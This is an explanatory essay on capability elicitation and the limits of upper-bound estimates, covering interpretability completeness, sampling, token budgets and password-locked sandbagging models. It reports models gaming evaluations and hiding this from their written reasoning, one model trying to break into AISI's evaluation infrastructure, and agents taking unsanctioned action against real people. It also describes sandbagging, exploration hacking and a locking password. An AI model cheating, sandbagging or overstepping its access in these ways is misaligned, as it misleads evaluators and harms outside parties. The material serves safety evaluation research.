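# Bounding what an AI model can do: elicitation methods and the limits of interpretability-based estimates

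## What it means to bound a model's capability

AI developers test their models before release, partly to find out what the models can do. In this kind of test, called a capability evaluation, an evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as finding bugs in computer programs, and counts how many it completes. Most of the models tested are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text piece by piece. Evaluators can reword the instructions, put worked examples in the prompt, allow the model more computation while it works (test-time compute), or run it in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. They can also train it further on similar tasks. Procedures that aim to bring a model's performance up to the best it can do are called elicitation.

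A test result can be read as a capability floor, or lower bound, because the model can do at least what it did in the test. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs a capability ceiling, which is the most the model could do in the hands of someone who tries hard. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a floor but, within the current paradigm, not a ceiling. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, has raised hopes of finding a ceiling another way.

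### Success, failure and the set of methods

If a model finds a fault in a program and a programmer confirms that the fault is real, then the model can find that fault, provided it did not guess or repeat an answer from its training data. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with that prompt and budget on that try. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists mundane reasons why a model might fail a single item, such as ambiguous wording or software that misreads the answer, and requires consistent failure across similar items before concluding that the model has a weakness. This helps rule out accidental failures, but not failures caused by a poor prompt that all the items share.

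The imbalance is a matter of logic. "The model can do this" needs one example, while "the model cannot do this" is a claim about every way of asking. To make the claim exact, let M be a model, let E be a stated set of elicitation methods, and let score(M, e) be the model's average score under method e. The model's capability relative to E is then

C(E) = max over e in E of score(M, e)

Each e is a whole setup. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) calls the background conditions of a test its operational context, following *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024). The 2025 paper lists these conditions as the access route, settings, tools, computing budget and hardware. The prompt and any further training also belong in e.

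If E is enlarged to a bigger set E′, every method in E is still available, so C(E) ≤ C(E′). A floor for E is therefore also a floor for every larger set, whereas a ceiling for E is guaranteed only for E and its subsets. For example, a proof that no prompt under a thousand words gets M above 30 percent would not rule out a higher score with a longer prompt or with fine-tuning (further training on a chosen task). "M cannot do X" is shorthand for "no method in E gets M to do X", so the reader needs to know what E was. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues similarly that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions describes only a testing configuration, and that such claims are typical of the literature.

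E has to exclude some methods, because with unlimited training an engineer could overwrite M's contents with those of a better model, and C(E) would no longer describe M. Researchers draw the limit in different places. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal state while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* counts fine-tuning as an ordinary elicitation method. The same model can therefore have different ceilings under these two conventions, even when there is no disagreement about the facts.

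*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) uses "upper bound" to mean the best performance that agents can reach under favourable conditions, for instance with a person on hand to clear infrastructure failures. The term can mislead, because a result obtained this way is a high lower bound on the model's capability and does not rule out better performance.

### An invented example

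Take one model, a hundred programming tasks, and four setups.

| Setup | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A: plain instruction | 12 |
| B: instruction with five worked examples | 19 |
| C: scaffold with a code runner and ten attempts | 41 |
| D: setup C after fine-tuning on 500 solved tasks | 58 |

M solves 12 tasks when someone simply asks, so 12 is a lower bound on its capability for any E that contains setup A. An evaluator who used only that result to report that M can do about an eighth of the tasks would have been off by a factor of almost five. The lower bound rises to 19 for anyone who can write a prompt and to 41 for anyone who can build the scaffold. For someone who can build the scaffold, the elicitation gap in the plain test, meaning the difference between measured performance and the best reachable, was therefore at least 29 points.

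The figure of 58 is a lower bound only if E permits fine-tuning. If the company keeps the model on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning, 58 is not a lower bound on what customers can get the model to do, though it still matters for a thief who copies the model and can fine-tune the copy.

C({A, B, C, D}) is 58, so 58 is a ceiling for those four setups. That ceiling is of little use because people outside the laboratory aren't limited to those four. A user might allow a hundred attempts, or fine-tune on 5,000 tasks. A user could also combine setups. If C solved three tasks on which D failed, running both and keeping whichever program works would give a score of 61. The four scores don't rule out 61, or even 95. For real models, *Frontier Lag* cites a finding by METR, an evaluation organisation, that differences in elicitation far outweighed differences between model versions on some tasks.

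The set E also grows after the test. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that a developer use a skilled red team (testers who play the attacker) to represent a particular class of attackers, such as lone terrorists, and compare the two groups' labour and skill. This works while models and methods stay fixed. But no red team can represent the whole machine-learning research community, so where methods keep improving, the developer has to forecast the improvement or repeat the evaluation.

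### Why a score might be low

M solved 12 of the 100 tasks. It may lack the ability to solve the other 88. It may have the ability, but the plain instruction fails to bring it out, in which case the capability is latent. Or M may have the ability and deliberately underperform, by its own choice or on someone's instruction, which is called sandbagging.

All three cases produce the same record of 12 successes and 88 failures, but they have very different implications for C(E). If the ability is absent, better prompts will achieve little. If it is latent, one good prompt may be enough, and someone may find that prompt long after release. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) uses the term capability overhang for abilities that a model has but the research community has not noticed. If the model withholds the ability, a hundred further prompts may all fail for the same reason, so their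 agreement is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent than it seems.

Redwood Research describes some intermediate cases. A model may still be averse to harmful tasks after its developer has trained it to help with anything. It may also imitate what a human would write when a less humanlike strategy would score higher. Both behaviors lower the score without any plan to deceive the evaluator.

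Evan Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, defines a capabilities evaluation as a test of whether a model could do a task if it were trying to. A test that uses only prompting has to assume that the model is trying. Fine-tuning on the task pushes the model to try, because training penalises wrong answers. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever good actions the model happens to take, so a model can give the training process nothing to reward by never taking them, which Hubinger calls exploration hacking. *The no sandbagging on checkable tasks hypothesis*, an essay of the same year, is more optimistic. It conjectures that, with rare exceptions, if a model that is not wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check the result, then existing training techniques can get the model to do it. If that is right, failure after serious training is good evidence that the model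 can't do such a task. But this is a hypothesis about training, and Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

### What interpretability adds

M's developer, at least, can also inspect its internals. A neural network consists of weights, numbers that are set during training and stay fixed during ordinary use. The network combines the weights with each input to compute further numbers, called activations. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents something recognisable, such as the fact that a name has already occurred in the sentence. Networks store many features in overlapping directions, which makes single activations hard to interpret. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate the activations as a sum of a few features. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers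 describe as carrying out one computation. They test such descriptions by ablation, replacing a component's output with another value to see what depends on it.

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary. The researchers found a circuit of 26 attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. Some of the heads detect that John occurs twice, others turn attention away from John, and others copy the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, the researchers ablated the heads outside it, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences about unrelated people, and measured how strongly the model favored Mary over John.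 The intact model scored 3.56, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, retaining 87 percent of the full performance.

This is evidence of faithfulness, which means that the mechanism the explanation describes exists in the model and produces the behavior. A further property is completeness, which means that the explanation leaves out nothing that matters. Wang and colleagues show the difference with a toy model that contains two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can do the task. A researcher who finds only one of them has a faithful explanation, but an incomplete one because it omits the other circuit.

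GPT-2 small turned out to contain something similar. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that copy the name, they expected the behaviour to fail, and the score fell by only 5 percent. Other heads, which do not normally do this job, had taken it over. So the researchers set a harder test. Remove the same group of heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and compare what remains:

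|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

where F is the average preference for the right name. For a complete circuit this difference is small for every K within the circuit. There are far too many groups to try, so the team sampled. Random groups and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A search that built up K head by head to make the difference as large as possible reached 3.09, which is 87 percent of the intact model's score (the same percentage as before, by coincidence). A cruder circuit that left out the backup heads had done about as well on faithfulness.

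Faithfulness is much easier to measure than completeness, because it takes one comparison rather than a search over circuits, as *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) points out. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) takes a shortcut by measuring what the model can still do after the circuit is removed. Faithfulness remains the usual guide for finding and judging circuits, according to *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), but it can mislead in both uses. The same paper constructs pairs of equally large circuits in which the one that scores higher on faithfulness reproduces the intact model's behaviour less well.

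Why does this matter for a ceiling? Write the score under method e as the part an explanation predicts, g(e), plus an unexplained remainder, r(e). Then

C(E) ≤ max g(e) + max r(e)

with both maxima taken over E. A faithful explanation has a small remainder on the inputs that the researchers tried, usually on average. The ceiling depends on the largest remainder over all of E, including prompts that nobody has tried. Backup heads are a warning here, since they contribute little until something disturbs the normal route. The remainder can also be negative. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which claims completeness only within the layers where its mechanism sits, a circuit of 189 heads on its own scored 0.89 on one version of the task against 0.55 for the intact model. The rest of the model was holding the score down, and a method that silenced it might push the score up.

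A catalogue of features has the same limitation. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that an instrument reading a model's internal state can show that a distinction is present, but can show that it is absent only where the instrument loses nothing of what it reads. A sparse autoencoder leaves a reconstruction error, so an ability missing from its list of features may be in that error.

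An upper bound on a model's capability requires evidence of completeness, but most circuit work shows only faithfulness. The central question is whether anyone can show completeness for a model large enough to worry about.

### The proposal to test understanding

The hope that understanding a model could make up for the limits of behavioural tests goes back to Hubinger's March 2023 post, *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*. He proposed evaluating the developer as well as the model, by testing whether the developer can explain what sort of model training produced and why. The required level of understanding would rise with the model's measured capabilities. He did not want to prescribe a technique, and interpretability was only one acceptable source of understanding.

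Hubinger was worried about alignment, or what a model would try to do. He thought a deceptive model could easily pretend to be well-behaved. He was less worried about capabilities, and wrote in a footnote that it would be "quite tricky" for a model to sandbag when its developers fine-tune it on the task in question. Using an understanding of a model to set an upper bound on its capability therefore extends his idea, and it faces the same difficulty he named, that nobody knew how to prove they understood a model.

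Hubinger objected that causal scrubbing, a method that tests an explanation by swapping activations the explanation treats as interchangeable, would accept the trivial explanation that the entire model is relevant to everything. That explanation is complete, but no one could calculate a bound from it. To support a ceiling on capability, an explanation has to be both complete and small enough to reason about. Hubinger also rejected successful prediction of a model's behaviour as a test of understanding, since a developer could predict well by training a similar model and watching it, and would understand no more than before. In a follow-up comment he added that a guarantee about a model should cover the worst case and should not depend on a narrow set of inputs.

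One reply to *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* described experiments at Redwood Research that come close to what an upper bound on capability requires. The experiments penalize larger explanations, and an adversary tries to bring back parts of the model that were left out of the explanation as unimportant. If the adversary can change the predictions by much, the explanation fails. Hubinger's own follow-up in July 2023 was less hopeful about the state of the art. It lists the key assumption that would make the results of each kind of evaluation trustworthy, but the entry for understanding-based evaluations is just "???".

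## How prompts, tools and computing budgets change measured capability

For now, evaluators find out what a model can do mainly by testing it again under better conditions. Many of the improvements, from clearer instructions to larger computing budgets, don't change the model's weights. They can raise the capability floor, but the gains may eventually stop, and the evaluator then has to decide whether that is the limit of the model or only of the methods tried so far.

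### Instructions and written reasoning

Instructions and worked examples show the model what counts as an answer. A model that finds the right number but writes it in the wrong place scores zero, and a couple of examples can be enough to fix this. Instructions can also change how the model approaches the work. In a note on ways to measure agents (models that act over many steps), METR observes that someone with a day to finish a job will plan differently from someone with a week. So ideally, evaluators would tell an agent its budget and the scoring rule, though METR considers it unclear how much difference this makes.

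A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token becomes input for the next. If the model writes out its reasoning first, it can store intermediate results in the text and build on them. Researchers call this chain of thought, and they have proved theorems about what it adds for some architectures. An evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do needs to allow it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead measures what models can do without it, testing 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks with no written reasoning before the answer.

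### Repeated attempts

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed the next time. Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.02, a hundred independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent.

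The formula also shows that a run of failures can prove little. If p is 0.003, an evaluator has about a 74 percent chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts, but a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one in 1,000. METR cites AlphaCode, an early program-writing system whose score rose from close to 0 percent on its first attempt to over 15 percent with 1,000 retries and over 30 percent with a million. The score rose more slowly than the formula predicts for a single task because a benchmark mixes tasks with very different values of p.

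Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts is correct, so it reflects what a user can achieve only if the user can tell which attempt is correct. An attacker can test a hundred candidate exploits by running them, but a patient has no similar way to check a hundred medical answers. According to results that METR quotes, the common ways of choosing among attempts without an automatic check, such as majority voting, stop improving after several hundred samples. A large k therefore belongs in E only if the people in question can check the results.

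The same money could instead buy one long attempt by an agent. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compares the two options by the quantity −ln(1 − p)/c, where p is the probability of success and c is the cost. This quantity stays constant as independent attempts are added, because making k of them multiplies both the numerator and the cost by k. In the paper's experiments, agents were less likely to succeed than repeated short attempts at equal cost.

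*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds that whether longer runs or more independent attempts improve performance more depends on the budget. It measures performance in Elo, the chess rating system, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Making ten times as many independent attempts always adds 400 points, because the best attempt is then ten times as likely to be in the larger batch as in the smaller one. With longer runs, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens at small budgets, but in the pooled results all of them gained less than that at the largest budgets. An evaluator who tries only long runs, or only short ones, can therefore miss part of what a model can do with a given number of tokens.

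### Tools and scaffolds

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that the memory a scaffold gives a model can, on its own, greatly affect measured capability. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, and its score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so badly on the benchmark. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which means summarising earlier work and continuing from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had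 an interest in a higher score, but the organisation behind the benchmark soon measured a bigger gap itself.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

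The 62.7 percent score used the highest available reasoning setting and the 99.9 percent score used one two steps lower, but the gap appears at every setting. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2 percent in the Standard harness and 96.7 percent in the adapter. At low effort, it scored 17.5 and 98.0 percent, so more reasoning did not always improve the score in the Standard harness.

ARC Prize reports both results. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the adapter to see how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The 99.9 percent score is the better lower bound on capability, and an evaluator with only the Standard harness would have left an elicitation gap of at least 37 points. Comparing one model's adapter score with another's Standard score is meaningless. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness,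 not the model* admits that the outlet's launch coverage did this when it compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness.

### Testing without refusals

A model fails a task to write an exploit if it refuses or if a safety filter blocks its output. Such failures are evidence about the safeguards but poor evidence about the model's ability, because someone may later get past the safeguards, for example with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems.

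Evaluators therefore ask developers for versions with refusals and filters off. METR (2026) received two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, the final one and one that it calls "railfree". AISI tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. These conditions carry risks. In the same report, AISI discloses that agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It discovered this after its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026.

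### Larger token budgets

Most tests of agents end a run after a fixed number of tokens, turns or hours. A run that ends this way counts as a failure, even if the model was halfway to a solution. AISI spent much of 2026 measuring how much these limits understate what models can do.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March, reports the first results of tests that AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran on a subset of their private cyber tasks. They tested models dating from November 2025 or earlier. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and models needed between 10 and 50 million tokens to solve about 8 percent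 of the tasks. An average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so a determined amateur could afford such runs. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to give precise success rates and that it could not separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work beyond cybersecurity by testing six models (Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro test software engineering, FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tests expert knowledge, and HealthBench tests clinical reasoning. All models used the same simple scaffold with compaction and could submit up to 999 answers in a run. Each model made ten runs per task, five with feedback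 on whether an answer was right and five without. A separate model ended the run if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

The researchers also reused AISI's data from two cyber tests. One consists of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack.

For the five main benchmarks, the table shows the average gain from the usual budget to the largest one tried. The last column shows the result when the researchers split that largest budget among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

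| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points | Solved with one run → ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% → 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% → 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% → 65.3% |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% → 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% → 78.4% |

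The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks were already large, so extending them added little. Scores on FrontierMath and HLE each rose by nearly 12 points, but the spread across models was almost as large as the gain, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, mainly because they solved tasks that older models never solved and solved them more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate a new model's capability by more than it understated its predecessor's.

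A later summary, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, restates the cyber results as time horizons. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. At the frontier, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is a lower bound, because all ten models that AISI ran on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the 50-million limit, and the latest ones scored even higher with over 100 million. The budget also affects how fast the field appears to progress, since the trend over the past year is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

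Why do some tasks need so many tokens? AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for it, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The relation is roughly a power law,

tokens ≈ a × (human time)^b

with b between about 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long takes ten times the tokens, and if b is 0.7 it takes about five times. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This is steeper than the fitted law, as it allows a thousandfold increase for sixty times the human time, so it is only a rough guide. Either way, a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens.

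Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that much of the extra compute in such results shouldn't be called "inference scaling", because larger tasks normally take more work, for people as well as models. This distinction matters for forecasts of AI progress, but it matters little for an upper bound on what a model can do. Whatever the extra compute is called, a test can't show whether the model can do a task if the budget runs out before even a competent agent could finish.

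### When a flat curve is evidence of a ceiling

HealthBench seems to provide the strongest evidence that scores reach a ceiling as the token budget grows. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times as large added only 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

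Yet ten separate runs with the same total number of tokens raised the share of HealthBench tasks solved from 50.1 to 78.4 percent. The two results are in different units, because HealthBench gives partial credit, but McFadyen and colleagues counted any score above a pass mark as a solution when comparing runs. A real user would also not know which of the ten answers was best. Even so, the curve was flat only for one way of using the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may lack the medical knowledge, the scaffold may suit the benchmark badly, or the grading model may no longer distinguish good answers from better ones.

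Their criterion for a plateau is the slope of the curve at the largest budget,

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where y is the score at a given budget and cap is the largest budget. They call the remaining growth weak if g is less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both met this criterion. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently got as far as it could, whereas Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

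A curve can also be flat because the range of budgets tested is narrow. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on an international joint testing exercise, one model gained almost nothing on the cyber benchmark Cybench when its budget doubled from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, even though it regularly ran into the limit. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues find in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens needed to solve a given task varies little from run to run on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success on that task rises fairly abruptly around a certain budget. The average over a benchmark rises smoothly because its tasks have different thresholds. If few tasks have thresholds between 2.5 and 5 million tokens, the curve will be flat there even if the model could solve many more tasks with 50 million.

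The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds plateaus for models from every release period, although the largest useful budget has grown over time. A plateau is reasonable evidence of a ceiling if it extends over at least a tenfold range of budgets and the runs end with tokens left because the model has nothing new to try. Restarts, feedback and other scaffolds should also fail to raise the score. On HealthBench, almost all the unsuccessful runs ended in repeated answers well before the tokens ran out, but restarts still helped. Even a plateau that passes all these checks is a ceiling only for setups like those tested.

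AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets. The evaluator raises the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks, and treats failures at smaller budgets as uninformative. The power law can supply a first guess. If an agent needs billions of tokens for a task that takes a human a week, then failing with 50 million tokens is almost no evidence that it can't do tasks of that length. The guess will need updating, since AISI expects that the relation may change as models learn to use fewer tokens. AISI also describes a criterion from Irregular called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Someone buying solutions could sensibly stop at the budget with the lowest cost per success, but a model may still solve more tasks with a larger budget, at a higher cost per success.

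### How many runs are enough

Some frontier tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens, so evaluators cannot repeat every task as often as they would like. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that stops repeating a task once further runs would add little. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) sets out the statistics. As results come in, the tool computes an interval that has, by default, a 97 percent probability of containing the true success rate. It stops when the interval is narrower than a threshold the evaluator chooses, such as 5 percentage points, or when the interval has practically stopped shrinking.

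Early stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare, because a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for. If the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the threshold. In a simple statistical model with no prior information about the success rate, this raises the number of consecutive failures needed to meet a 5-point threshold from about 80 to about 420.

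Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned runs. It saved 57 to 97 percent of the runs, and no average score changed by more than 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. But none of the nine settings had a success rate below 1 percent, so the experiment did not test the safeguard for rare successes, which Pilditch checked separately. The experiment also used exam questions and writing tasks, whose runs are short. More importantly, optstop reduces uncertainty only about the setup being tested. It can help establish that a model succeeds 2 percent of the time with 2.5 million tokens, but the evaluator still has to run the model with 50 million tokens to find out how often it succeeds with that budget.

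### Scores that overstate capability

High scores can also mislead. When McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer on HLE was right, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points, compared with 9.3 points without that feedback. The larger gain is a lower bound only for people who have some way to check answers to expert questions. Cheating is a worse problem because the model may not have done the task at all.

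In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats the runs in which the model cheated.

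| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. This gives a cautious lower bound, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of these tasks honestly if no shortcut had been available. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as robust. The time-horizon test could not have supported METR's conclusion that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. METR based that conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term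 trend in AI capabilities.

In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models, from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. An automated monitor found these cases and may have missed others. The rates count attempts, so they do not show how much cheating raised any score. AISI reads the transcripts behind its published results by hand and knows of no cheating that this review missed.

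Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 left no reasoning in 87 percent of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40 percent.

A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible to solve. The model working on it tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside internet service. AISI thinks this could have succeeded against a less secure system. If it had, an evaluator who looked only at the score might have recorded the task as solved.

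## Experiments on models whose hidden capabilities are known

To find out how much an elicitation method can miss, researchers test it on a model whose true ability they already know. They take a model that does a task well, train it to do badly under ordinary conditions, and keep a secret way of restoring its performance. Then they apply the elicitation method without the secret and measure how much of the performance comes back. Researchers call models built to show a particular behaviour "model organisms".

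*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses convenient names for the scores. The topline t is the score with the secret, the suppressed level l is the score without it, and the gap is the difference between them. If s is the score after elicitation, the method has recovered the fraction

R = (s − l) / (t − l)

If a model solves 20 percent of problems when locked, 60 percent with the secret and 50 percent after elicitation, then R = (50 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 30/40, or 75 percent.

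### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard version of this design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. For each problem, they collected one answer from a strong model and one from a much weaker model. They fine-tuned the strong model to give the strong answer if a password appeared at both the start and end of the prompt, and the weak answer otherwise. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, to teach the model to respond only to the right one.

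The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining the error in a faulty program, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. On the coding task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to imitate the poor answers of Pythia-1B, a far smaller model.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, unlocked these models with very little data. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer contains less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise.

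The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, as demonstrations, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their topline, and adding examples didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, because Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

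Unlocking usually carried over to other problems. After training on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, a model did about as well in the other areas as if it had seen examples from all of them. This also worked when each area had its own password, though on MMLU, training on some subjects carried over better than training on others.

Reinforcement learning uses a grader to score the model's own attempts, so it needs no demonstrations. In a variant called expert iteration, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code critiques. It did much worse on maths, because a model that imitates Pythia-1B almost never solves a maths problem, which leaves almost nothing to reward. Models locked to produce random text did not improve at all.

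### A harder lock

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, tested a wider range of elicitation methods on a password lock and on a tougher lock based on circuit breaking. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes how to build a circuit-breaking lock. The researcher first password-locks the model, then trains it further so that, without the password, a band of middle layers pushes the activations away from what they would have been. This second stage disturbs the internal state the model would use to work out a good answer, whereas a password lock alone trains only the output.

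On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability from both kinds of model, but steering the models' activations failed. The prompting methods included few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, and prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's answer. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken models. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) summarises the paper as finding that fine-tuning was the most effective method in general.

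A prompt only has to change one letter to correct a multiple-choice answer, but a program has to be right over many lines, and a method that corrects the first few words may not keep the model writing correct code. This would explain the difference, and it suggests that evaluators shouldn't judge an elicitation method by multiple-choice tests if they want to use it on agents.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) study the same two kinds of lock, as well as models instructed to answer badly. For the instructed models, they compared how the activity of attention heads varies together during honest answering and during sandbagging. When the models sandbagged, some heads lost many of their links to the group they normally vary with. In all four models tested, switching off those heads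 recovered more of the suppressed MMLU accuracy than switching off the same number of random heads. It reduced accuracy on honest answering by at most 1.25 percentage points.

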